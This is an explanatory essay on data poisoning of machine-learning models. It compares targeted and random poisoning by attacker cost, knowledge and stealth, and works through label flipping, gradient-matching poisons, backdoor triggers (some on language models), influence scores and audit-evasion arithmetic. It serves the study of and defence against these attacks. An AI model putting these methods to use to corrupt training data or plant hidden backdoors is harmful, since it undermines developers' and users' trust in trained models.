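# Stealth and cost in targeted and random data poisoning

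## What targeted and random poisoning are, and what an attacker pays for each

Data poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Developers now collect much of their training data from the open web, users and paid annotators, so an outsider can often slip examples into it.

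An attacker with that access can identify the few examples that would have the most effect, which takes computation and some knowledge of the model, or can corrupt a large number without that analysis. A handful of bad examples is easier to overlook than thousands, so the attacker seems to be trading effort for stealth. How far that holds depends on how "targeted", "cost" and "stealth" are defined.

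### A spam filter with false labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 emails, and somebody has marked each one as spam or legitimate. The emails are the training data and the marks are their labels. A simple filter keeps a number, or weight, for every word, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and classes the message as spam if the total is above zero. Training sets the weights. It begins with arbitrary values and compares the filter's verdicts with the labels, and a loss function turns the disagreement into a single number. For each email a calculation then gives the gradient, which records how the loss on that email would change if each weight rose a little. Every training step moves the weights against the average gradient. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, write the step in essentially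 this form:

new θ = θ − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's parameters (its weights), η is the step size, m is the number of examples, L is the loss, and f(xᵢ) is the filter's output for email xᵢ, whose label is yᵢ.

Each training example contributes one term to the gradient sum, and a poisoner changes some of those terms. If someone flips the label on a bank's monthly notice from legitimate to spam, that email's gradient pushes the weights of "account" and "statement" towards spam. One flip among 1,000 examples barely changes the sum. If the attacker flips fifty bank notices, they all push the same few weights, and the filter may start to discard bank mail. When the fifty flips are instead scattered over the whole collection, they push many weights in different directions, and much of their effect cancels.

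Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, ran a calculated version of this attack on Spambase, a public collection of labelled emails. They trained a linear classifier on 100 emails at a time and flipped the labels that their search rated most damaging. Flipping 20 of the 100 labels raised the average error to 4.5 times its original level.

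### Two questions inside the word "targeted"

Most researchers use "targeted" to describe an attack's aim. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, a targeted attack makes the model misclassify a specific set of inputs, and an indiscriminate attack raises its error on test inputs in general. Other papers use the word differently. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), the target is an entire model that the attacker wants training to produce. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes a method named Targeted Adversarial Poisoning that can be used to lower overall accuracy.

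The balance of stealth and cost depends mainly on how the attacker picks the corrupted examples, which none of these uses specifies. Here, targeted poisoning means that the attacker chooses or crafts the examples for their expected effect, and random poisoning means that the attacker draws them without regard to what each one does. The attacker's goal is a separate matter. A narrow goal is to make the model fail only on chosen inputs (papers call this a targeted or integrity attack), and a broad goal is to lower its overall accuracy (an indiscriminate or availability attack).

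Researchers have built all four combinations. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), a well-known example of targeted poisoning with a narrow goal, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs.

| | Narrow goal | Broad goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted poisoning** | Geiping and colleagues made faint changes to 0.1% of the training images, and newly trained models misclassified one photograph chosen in advance. | Paudice and colleagues flipped the 20 labels in 100 that their search rated most damaging, and the error on Spambase rose 4.5-fold. |
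| **Random poisoning** | Hong and colleagues stamped a white square on a randomly picked 1% of clothing images, labelled them "coat" and added them to the training data, so that the square became a trigger. | Hong and colleagues flipped labels at random; poisons equal to 40% of the clean data cost the classifier about 3% of its accuracy. |

The white square is the trigger for a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains the trigger. This counts as random poisoning because the attacker designs the square once and does not care which images carry it. The boundary between random and targeted poisoning is not perfectly sharp. Geiping and colleagues take photographs from the class they want the model to answer with, and they compute how to change the pixels but not which of those photographs to alter.

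The attacks in the top left and bottom right of the table differ in both their goal and how their examples were chosen. A faint attack on a single photograph leaves overall accuracy alone largely because its goal is narrow, however carefully the examples were made. Measuring the benefit of choosing examples therefore requires comparing attacks with the same goal. Hong and colleagues did this with a two-class clothing task. At the 40% level, random flips lowered accuracy by 2.8% of its clean value, and an optimised attack lowered it by 17.8%. However, their optimised attacker could alter more than labels, and they call that attack unrealistic. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) makes a closer comparison by restricting both attackers to the same number of flips, and the optimised flips again consistently did more damage.

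### Examples, computation and knowledge

The poison budget is the number of training examples that the attacker can corrupt or add, given as a count or as a share of the data. Random label flipping requires a larger budget. NIST warns that an attacker who wants to degrade a whole model by flipping labels may need to control a large percentage of the dataset. Crafted examples can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, poisoning as few as 1% of the points reduced a neural network to random guessing. In a targeted attack, the budget also depends on which input the attacker wants the model to get wrong. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) proposes a "poisoning distance", which uses gradients to estimate how hard it is to make the model fail on a particular input.

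Random poisoning saves the attacker computation. Finding the most damaging flips means solving one optimisation problem inside another, because the attacker must search over sets of labels and the damage from each set depends on the model that training would produce from it. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 emails out of 100, so Paudice and colleagues pick one label at a time. They train a classifier with each remaining email's label flipped in turn, keep the flip that does the most harm, and repeat. Flipping 20 labels among 100 emails this way takes 1,810 training runs, which is little for a linear classifier on 100 emails but infeasible for a large network. For large networks, the computation needed depends heavily on the method. Geiping and colleagues estimate that an earlier technique, MetaPoison, would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, whereas theirs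 took less than four hours.

Knowledge is what the attacker has to find out about the victim. Hong and colleagues count four parts: the training data, the input features the victim uses, the learning algorithm, and the model's parameters. Cinà and colleagues add the test inputs, because an attack built around one photograph may not work on another. An attacker who knows everything has white-box access, while one who knows nothing about the system's internals has black-box access. Randomly flipping labels requires only the ability to change some of them. Attackers who know only the training data have done poorly against deep networks, according to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022).

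An attacker can use more computation to compensate, to some extent, for not knowing the victim's model, or to make poisons harder to notice. Someone who cannot see the model can train a substitute, craft poisons against it and hope that they also work on the victim's. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, poisons that Geiping and colleagues made with a single network of one design succeeded 45% of the time against that design and 8% of the time against an older one, VGG11. When they crafted the poisons against six networks of three designs, including VGG11, success against VGG11 rose to 35%. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between computation and stealth, in which optimised perturbations can be more effective and harder to notice than fixed trigger patterns but take more computation.

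### Two oracles

Theorists often model an attacker's knowledge as access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question. Two oracles provide most of what a targeted poisoner needs.

A gradient oracle tells the attacker how a training example would move the model's parameters. Geiping and colleagues approximate one with a trained network that anyone can download. They compute the gradient that the victim photograph would produce if it carried the false label, then adjust the pixels of the poisons until the poisons' combined gradient points in the same direction. The quantity they minimise is

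1 − cos(gradient of the falsely labelled target, summed gradient of the poisons)

which falls to zero when the directions coincide. A developer who later trains on these images, with their correct labels, takes steps that also carry the model towards the wrong answer on the target. The approximation has a gap in it. The supporting theorem assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout the developer's training, whereas the attacker aligns them at a single setting of the parameters. In the experiments the alignment mostly carried over.

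A profitability oracle is any means of learning how much a candidate poison, or a set of them, would gain the attacker. The term is only descriptive, and researchers refer instead to influence scores or to queries that train and test a model. The search by Paudice and colleagues is the clearest example, because it retrains the model to measure the gain from each label flip. It assumes that the attacker has the victim's training data and a separate set of test emails, and knows the learning algorithm. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic but defend it as a worst case. An influence score avoids the repeated training by estimating, usually from gradients, how much one example changes a chosen output of the model. An attacker with a gradient oracle can therefore build a profitability oracle that takes little computation but can be wrong.

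Two label flips that each seem weak may have a large effect together, and the effects of two strong flips may overlap. So the one-at-a-time search can miss the best set, as Paudice and colleagues acknowledge.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter in 2008, also built a defence that trains the filter with and without each incoming email and rejects the email if including it lowers accuracy. The defence caught every message of a "dictionary attack", in which the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary English words so that legitimate mail starts to look like spam. It could not pick out the messages of a "focused attack", which contain words expected in one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The defender has no copy of that email to test the filter on, while the attacker can use what they know about it to estimate how much a focused message will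 help.

### Stealth in the data and stealth in the metrics

Data-level stealth is how hard it is to find the poisoned examples by inspecting the training data. Metric-level stealth is how little the attack changes the accuracy figures that the developer monitors. A narrow goal helps preserve metric-level stealth, while a broad goal reduces it by definition. NIST notes that routinely monitoring those figures usually reveals an availability attack.

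An attack can be hard to detect from a model's accuracy but easy to detect by inspecting the data, or the reverse. The crudest way to make a model call a particular otter photograph a dog is to add that photograph to the training set with the label "dog". This hardly changes overall accuracy, but anyone who looks at the example sees the error. Random label flips leave the inputs unchanged, so, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, they introduce no strange-looking artefacts. A single flipped label can pass for an annotator's mistake, but many flips lower accuracy enough for the developer to notice.

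An individual targeted poison is often no better hidden than a random one. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) compared random label flips with informed flips and optimised poisons, and found that the random flips did the least damage and were the hardest to detect. Paudice and colleagues explain that the most damaging labels to flip tend to belong to examples deep inside their own class, where a false label stands out among its neighbours. Geiping and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting how far any pixel could change, and their poisons were spread so evenly among the clean images that filters did little better than chance. Choosing which examples to poison lets an attacker use fewer of them, but to hide each one the attacker has to add a further constraint to the optimisation.

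How large a trace looks also depends on what a developer counts. In one version of the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues added 204 messages, which made up 2% of the mailbox but held about seven times as many word tokens as all the original mail. The attack would be much easier to notice by counting words than by counting messages.

### What "scales linearly" can mean

People who call random poisoning cheap but weak often add that it scales linearly. That can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

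It may mean that damage grows in proportion to the number of corrupted examples in a dataset of fixed size. If 100 random flips lowered the spam filter's accuracy by half a percentage point, 200 would lower it by a full point. An averaging argument supports this when the corrupted share is small, but targeted poisoning can follow the same pattern. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies an adversary who corrupts examples to spoil one particular prediction. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the corrupted share when some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly. Without that assumption, the excess error grows roughly with the square root of the share, so the first 1% of corrupted data adds as much to the bound as the next 3%.

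Some backdoor experiments on language models suggest that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisons, regardless of dataset size. The alternative is that the number grows in proportion to the dataset, so an attacker who needs to corrupt 1% of the examples must corrupt 100 out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million. Proportional growth is plausible because the training formula averages over all examples, so each one has less influence as the dataset grows. Anyone who takes a poisoning percentage from one dataset and applies it to a larger one is assuming proportional growth.

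The phrase can also describe the attacker's work. For random flips, this work grows in proportion to the number of poisons, since every flip is one more edit. The same holds for gradient matching, because the calculation runs only over the poisons. With greedy search, the work grows much faster. If the dataset grows tenfold and the poisoned share stays the same, the attacker needs ten times as many flips, must try about ten times as many candidates for each, and waits about ten times as long for every training run, so the total work grows roughly a thousandfold.

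## Why random damage grows linearly and chosen examples do more

When each corrupted example changes a model only slightly, the effects of several corruptions roughly add up. A random poisoner gets the average effect from each example, so the expected damage grows linearly with the number of examples corrupted. A targeted poisoner does more damage by choosing the examples with the largest effects. Its advantage per example depends on how much the effects vary, and shrinks as it moves on to examples with smaller effects.

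### The effect of one corrupted example

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Let z stand for an example together with its label, N for the number of training examples, and L(z, θ) for the loss on z when the model has parameters θ. Training finds θ̂, the parameters that minimise the average loss:

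R(θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

At that minimum the average gradient, ∇R(θ̂), is zero. Suppose one example z now receives a small extra weight ε. Training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the best parameters shift by some small amount Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, which records how quickly the average gradient changes as each parameter moves. Dropping terms that multiply two small quantities leaves

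HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The gradient on its own gives the direction in which the example pushes. Multiplying by H⁻¹ corrects for the resistance of the other examples, so a push goes further in a direction that hardly affects their losses.

Corrupting z into z′ takes a weight of 1/N away from z and gives it to z′. The attacker wants to raise some quantity A, which could be the loss on one photograph or the average loss on all test inputs. If a is the gradient of A with respect to the parameters, and aᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row, then

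effect of changing z into z′ ≈ −(1/N) · aᵀH⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

This is the influence score of the corruption, and a positive score means the attacker gains. Because of the factor 1/N, one corruption has a tenth of the effect in a dataset ten times the size, other things being equal.

The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which training has reached. Neural networks rarely meet those conditions. Koh and Liang checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, their correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

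### The average and the upper tail

If corrupting example i has effect eᵢ, then to a first approximation the effect of corrupting a set of examples is the sum of their individual effects. An attacker who picks n of the N examples at random includes each one with probability n/N, so the expected total is n times the average effect, however the effects are distributed. An attacker who can choose ranks the examples by effect and takes the n largest.

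Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the effects follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, in whatever units the attacker uses for damage. About 37% of the corruptions would then have a negative effect and work against the attacker. Corrupting 100 examples at random yields about 100 units, give or take 30. For the chooser, the expected total is

n · (μ + σ · φ(t)/α)

where μ is the mean effect, σ is the standard deviation, α is the corrupted share n/N, t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. At a share of 1%, φ(t)/α is about 2.67. The best 100 examples therefore have an average effect of 1 + 3 × 2.67, or about 9, and yield about 900 units together. A random poisoner would have to corrupt about 900 examples to match them.

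The advantage of choosing falls as the budget grows, because the attacker uses the most damaging examples first. At 1,000 corruptions, the chosen examples have an average effect of about 6.3, so they do about 6.3 times as much damage as the same number drawn at random. At 10,000, the attacker corrupts every example, so choosing gives no advantage.

The ratio of nine depends on the mean and spread. If the mean effect were 0.1 instead of 1, the best 100 corruptions would still yield about 810 units, but a random poisoner would need about 8,100 examples to match them. Narrow goals may often have a low mean effect like this, because a random label flip has no particular tendency to push one chosen photograph towards one chosen wrong answer. If every poison carried the same trigger and had the same effect, choosing among them would gain nothing. Real backdoor poisons vary in their effects. In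 *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found that attack success on a language model ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which poisons they used.

Whoever chooses the examples also needs to know their effects. If the scores and true effects are jointly normal, the gain over a random draw is proportional to the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.86, the 100 highest-scoring examples yield about 790 units. With a correlation of 0.5 they yield about 500, and with no correlation they yield 100, the same as a random draw.

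### What an auditor would find

If an auditor inspects 50 records drawn at random and recognises any poison on sight, the chance of finding at least one poisoned record is 1 − (1 − α)⁵⁰, where α is the poisoned share of the data. That chance is about 40% for the chooser, who corrupts 1% of the records, and 99% for the random poisoner, who corrupts 9% to do the same damage.

| Chosen corruptions | Random corruptions with the same total effect | Chance of finding a chosen poison | Chance of finding a random poison |
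|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 110 | 5% | 43% |
| 100 | about 900 | 40% | 99% |
| 1,000 | about 6,300 | 99% | almost 100% |

Choosing which 1,000 examples to corrupt still does more than six times as much damage as corrupting 1,000 at random, but it gives the attacker almost no protection from this audit. With a larger audit, choosing would also give little protection to smaller attacks. An auditor who inspected about 470 records would be as likely to catch the attacker who chose 100 examples as an auditor who inspected 50 would be to catch the one who corrupted 900 at random.

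The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the auditor recognises every poison. If an auditor noticed every chosen poison but only one random flip in nine, the two attackers would run the same risk of being caught. Such a gap is realistic for label flips, because the most damaging ones tend to stand out, but much less so for poisons that differ from clean images by only a few faint pixels.

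Auditors can also use influence scores to decide what to inspect. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then ranked the emails by how strongly each one affected the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking them at random or in order of their loss. An auditor who ranks records this way does not know the attacker's goal, so poisons with a narrow goal may not rank near the top.

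### The price of choosing

Random poisoning requires no scoring. Paudice and colleagues score each candidate label flip with a training run. If one run takes 20 passes through the data, scoring 10,000 candidate corruptions this way would take 200,000 passes.

A gradient oracle makes this far cheaper. Computing H⁻¹ directly is out of the question for a large network, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid ever writing the matrix down. They approximate the single vector s = H⁻¹a by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian of one training example, an operation that takes about as long as computing a gradient. Each candidate's score then needs only its gradients and a product with s:

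score = −(1/N) · sᵀ[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

In the digit experiment, 50,000 of these multiplications gave accurate scores for a dataset of 55,000 examples. If the same holds here, scoring all 10,000 candidates takes about as much work as three passes through the data: one to find s, one for the clean gradients and one for the corrupted gradients. Measured computing times depend on the model and the method, but even if these figures are far off, scoring would take much less work than 200,000 passes.

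In the example, the attacker needs 800 fewer corruptions by using the scores. Choosing is worthwhile if scoring is less of a burden than placing those 800 corruptions and running the added risk of discovery. The calculation leaves out what it takes to obtain the data and a good copy of the model, both of which the attacker needs to compute the gradients.

### The two-level problem behind crafted poisons

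So far the attacker has picked from a fixed list of corruptions. Someone who crafts poisons also decides what each one contains. As in the search for the most damaging label flips, one optimisation problem sits inside another:

outer problem: choose the poisons P that maximise A(θ*(P))

inner problem: θ*(P) is the θ that minimises the total loss on the clean data and P

The developer solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker tries to solve the outer one in advance. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses this two-level form for attacks with a broad goal. For a narrow goal, both levels become minimisations, because the attacker wants a low loss on the chosen input with the wrong label.

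The attack is computationally demanding because of θ*(P). To learn whether a slightly darker pixel would help, the attacker has to work out how the trained parameters would respond. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, early attacks on classical models relied on solving the inner problem exactly. The influence function then gives the parameters' response, and Koh and Liang note that their own attack is mathematically equivalent to earlier gradient-based attacks on such models.

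Deep networks have no exact solution, so attackers simulate a few steps of training and trace the gradient back through them to the poisons, which is called unrolling. They must repeat this every time they adjust the poisons, usually on several networks so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Geiping and colleagues calculate that an unrolling attack from 2020 needed the equivalent of 8,640 ordinary passes through the data. It used three training steps, doubled for the backward calculation, and repeated them for 60 adjustments on 24 networks. Their own method, gradient matching, avoids unrolling. In a 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a scalable and practical way to poison deep networks with a broad goal.

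*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) argues that attackers can avoid the heavy computation of solving the nested problem when the target model is linear.

A few crafted examples can strongly influence a model. Koh and Liang trained the final layer of an image network on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, and the model classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. They then tried to flip each of those 591 predictions separately by making imperceptible changes to training pictures. Altering one training picture flipped 335 of the predictions (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had access to the entire network and retrained the final layer after each of up to 100 adjustments. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

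### The same calculation in statistics

Economists face a version of this problem without an attacker when they want to know whether a published finding depends on a handful of the people in the study. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how far an estimate could move if someone deleted a small share of the data, such as the most influential 1%. They compute an influence score for every observation, sort the scores and add up those at one end, which avoids trying every possible set of deletions.

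They applied the method to a trial of microcredit in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to credit changed business profits by −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 households changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant and opposite in sign to the original estimate.

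Unlike random corruption, random deletion has no first-order effect on average, only a scatter around zero. This is because the average gradient is zero at the fitted estimate, so the influence scores for deleting each observation sum to zero. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the scores after multiplying each by N. Deleting a random 1% of 10,000 observations typically moves the estimate by about 0.001σ, while deleting the most influential 1% moves it by about 0.0266σ if the scores follow a normal distribution. With a million observations, the effect of random deletion falls to 0.0001σ, but the effect of deleting the most influential 1% stays at 0.0266σ. A small standard error measures random variation, so it doesn't show that an estimate is safe from someone who chooses which observations to delete.

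The value 0.0266 also reproduces the earlier example: multiplied by 10,000 examples and a standard deviation of 3, it gives 798 units, and the average effect of 100 corruptions adds 100. Broderick and colleagues computed the same quantity for other distributions, and their results show how much the factor of nine depends on the bell curve. The largest possible value at 1% is 0.0995, which occurs when all the chosen examples have equal effects. With the same mean and standard deviation as before, the best 100 corruptions would then yield about 3,100 units. For a sample from the Cauchy distribution, in which a few enormous values account for most of the spread, the value is 0.0022 and the best 100 corruptions would yield only about 170 units.

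In a heavy-tailed case like the Cauchy, most of the benefit comes from the first few examples. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, studied the largest influence a set of examples can have in linear regression as the dataset grows. If the data have heavy tails and the set stays at a fixed size, this influence follows a Fréchet distribution, under which extremely large values remain plausible. If the data have light tails, or the set slowly grows with the dataset, it follows a Gumbel distribution, under which such values are much less likely. A handful of chosen examples may therefore do far more damage in one dataset than in another that looks similar on average.

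### Where the straight line fails

**Saturation.** Damage stops growing in proportion to the poisons once they dominate the part of the model they affect. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derive the curve for a backdoor in linear regression. They start with purely random inputs, half labelled −1 and half +1. The attacker takes a share θ of the dataset from the −1 half, adds a fixed trigger of strength α to each input, and changes the label to +1. (Here θ and α have the meanings that Granziol and Flynn give them.) Random-matrix theory, which describes how large tables of random numbers behave, then gives the model's average output on a new input that carries the trigger. With more examples than input features and negligible regularisation (the penalty that keeps a model's weights small), the output is proportional to

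α²θ / (1 + α²θ)

While α²θ is much smaller than 1, the denominator hardly changes and the output grows linearly with the poisoned share. For a trigger of strength 10, poisoning 0.1% of the data produces 9% of the maximum effect, 1% produces half, and 10% produces 91%. The tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the effect by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase less than doubles it. Granziol and Flynn saw the same steep rise and plateau in an image network trained on ImageNet. This result concerns random poisoning and supports the linear claim only for small shares.

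In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) finds a similar curve for kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs and can approximate very wide neural networks. With m nearly identical poisons in a dataset of size N, the change in the output at the trigger is proportional to m / (Nλ + km), where λ is the strength of the regularisation and k is the similarity of a poison to itself. The attack reaches half its maximum effect at m = Nλ/k. This number grows in proportion to the dataset if λ stays fixed, but remains constant if the developer reduces λ in proportion to 1/N. So even in this simple model, whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisons depends on how the developer sets the regularisation.

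A classifier's score can move a long way before it crosses the threshold that changes its answer. Suppose that in the 10,000-example calculation the model misclassifies the attacker's chosen input only when the total effect reaches 500 units. The chooser needs about 52 corruptions to reach that total, and the random poisoner needs about 500. If both have a budget of 100, the chooser succeeds easily, while the random poisoner expects 100 units with a standard deviation of 30 and has practically no chance. The ninefold difference in effect therefore produces a near-total difference in attack success rate.

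The linear term can also vanish. If the attacker wants to raise the model's average loss on clean data, and training has already minimized that loss, then the gradient a and every first-order influence score are zero. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under smoothness conditions a small poisoned share ε moves the parameters in proportion to ε but raises the clean loss in proportion to ε², so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. If chosen poisons move the parameters nine times as far as random ones in the same direction, they do 81 times the damage, but a random poisoner still needs only nine times as many examples to match them, as in the linear case.

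Halder and colleagues also trained language models on randomly poisoned text. The relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, followed a power of ε that was not a whole number and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They propose that this happens because rare examples carry much of the signal in heavy-tailed data. In a simplified regression with such data, the exponent depends on the ratio of examples to input dimensions. For one choice of tail, it is about 0.67 when that ratio stays fixed and 1.5 when examples far outnumber dimensions. An exponent below 1 means that each added poison does less harm than the one before, and an exponent above 1 means that each does more. To extend this result to real language models, Halder and colleagues rely on a hypothesis about how those models train, which they support with numerical evidence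 but do not prove.

**Examples that interact.** Adding up influence scores ignores what the examples do to one another. For a regression with a single coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give the exact change in the coefficient from deleting a set S:

change = (sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the examples that remain)

Here xᵢ is the input and rᵢ is the residual, the gap between the true outcome and the fitted line. Each deletion adds a term to the numerator but also shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect of the other deletions. Suppose the xᵢ² of the whole dataset sum to 100, and five identical examples each have xᵢ² = 10 and xᵢrᵢ = 5. Deleting one changes the coefficient by 5/90, and deleting all five changes it by 25/50, nine times as much. Adding copies has the opposite result because each copy enlarges the denominator. One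 new copy changes the coefficient by 5/110, and five change it by 25/150, only 3.7 times as much. The saturation curves above have the same form.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) uses the term amplification for groups whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their members' individual effects, and cancellation for groups that have less effect than some of their members would alone. Both can mislead an attacker who picks the points with the highest individual scores. A search that adds one point at a time can also fail. Konrad and Kuschnig construct a dataset of five points in which the search first takes the point with the largest individual effect. It can then never reach the best set of three, which doesn't include that point.

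For this regression, they found an efficient algorithm for identifying the best set. It starts with a guess at the largest achievable change, uses that guess to score each example in a way that accounts for both numerator and denominator, and selects the k examples with the highest scores. It then updates the guess and repeats until the set stops changing. Each round takes time proportional to the number of examples, whereas checking every set of 10 out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. The shortcut depends on the simple ratio in the formula, which large networks lack. Muhamed and colleagues count about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 poisons from 900 candidates, and measuring the effect of any one set directly takes a full training run.

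Inexact individual scores can still be useful. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted and actual effects for many kinds of groups in real datasets. The predictions were often far off in size but correlated well with the true effects, although the paper also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. An attacker with such scores could often tell which of two groups would do more damage, but could not rely on them to calculate how many poisons an attack needs.

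## What theorems say about the value of knowledge to an attacker

In the example of 10,000 possible corruptions, an attacker who accurately ranked them by effect could do nine times as much damage as one who picked at random. Such a ranking requires some knowledge of the training data, their source, or the inputs the model will later face. Learning theorists have worked out how much some of this knowledge helps an attacker, and have also found limits that apply even to an attacker who knows everything.

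### Random errors and malicious errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner whose training labels are each wrong with probability η, regardless of the example. The learner has a list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

A rule that misjudges a share d of inputs disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

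d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. Every other rule disagrees with more, as long as η is below one half. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them, and a rule that misjudges 5% of emails disagrees with 41%. Random errors narrow the gap between good and bad rules but don't change their ranking, and a learner with enough emails can measure the gap. When η reaches one half, the gap disappears because the labels are no better than coin tosses.

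A learner needs more examples when some labels are wrong. Suppose it must choose among a million rules, with 99% confidence that the chosen rule's error is below 5%. About 370 examples are enough if every label is correct. By Angluin and Laird's argument, about 42,000 are enough if 20% of labels are wrong, and about 380,000 if 40% are. They also showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can be computationally infeasible.

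This is consistent with random damage growing linearly, because that calculation held the dataset size fixed. The theorem also requires errors to fall evenly on all inputs, which random poisoning in the wider sense does not necessarily produce. In Hong and colleagues' white-square backdoor, for instance, more poisons would only have reinforced the false pattern.

Kearns and Li (1993) analysed a much stronger adversary in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. With probability η, the adversary replaces the next example with any input and label it likes. It knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. For a very wide range of problems, no learner can guarantee an error smaller than about η against this adversary, however much data it collects.

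To see why, suppose there are only two possible rules, which differ only on whether bank notices are spam, and that these notices make up 5% of genuine mail. An adversary who controls about 4.8% of the examples can add bank notices with the wrong label until the learner sees equal numbers marked "spam" and "legitimate". The data then look the same whichever rule is correct, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of 5%.

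The malicious adversary also chooses which inputs appear, so the difference between a limit of one half and a limit of about 5% is not due to knowledge alone. In the bank-notice attack, the adversary has to know how common the notices are and their correct label, but it does not need to see the training set.

### Seeing the training set first

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) compared two attackers who differ only in whether they can see the training set. The learner they attack performs feature selection, which means finding the few measurements that matter to an outcome. In one example, the data are patient records, and a drug company wants an irrelevant measurement to look like a cause of a disease so that it can promote a medicine.

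They define a game between an attacker and a challenger who trains the model. In the data-oblivious version:

1. The attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and the distribution of the data, writes k poisoned records.
2. The challenger draws n clean records from the distribution.
3. The challenger selects features with and without the poisons, and the attacker wins if the two selections differ.

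The data-aware version swaps the first two steps, and the challenger shows the attacker the clean records. Both versions limit the size of values in a poisoned record, because otherwise a single record could outweigh all the rest.

The challenger selects features with LASSO, a form of linear regression that minimises

(1/n) · ‖Y − Xθ‖² + (2λ/n) · Σ|θⱼ|

Here X holds the records, Y holds the outcomes and θ holds the coefficients, one for each feature. The second term penalises large coefficients, and with a suitable λ it makes the coefficients of unhelpful features exactly zero. LASSO selects the features whose coefficients are not zero.

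Deng and colleagues prove that the success rates of data-oblivious and data-aware attackers can differ by almost any amount. For any budget k and any two probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, there is a feature-selection problem in which LASSO almost always finds the right features from clean data, no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time, and some data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time. The proof assumes independent Gaussian features and a linear outcome with Gaussian noise, and it relies on being free to choose the number of records and the number and scale of the features.

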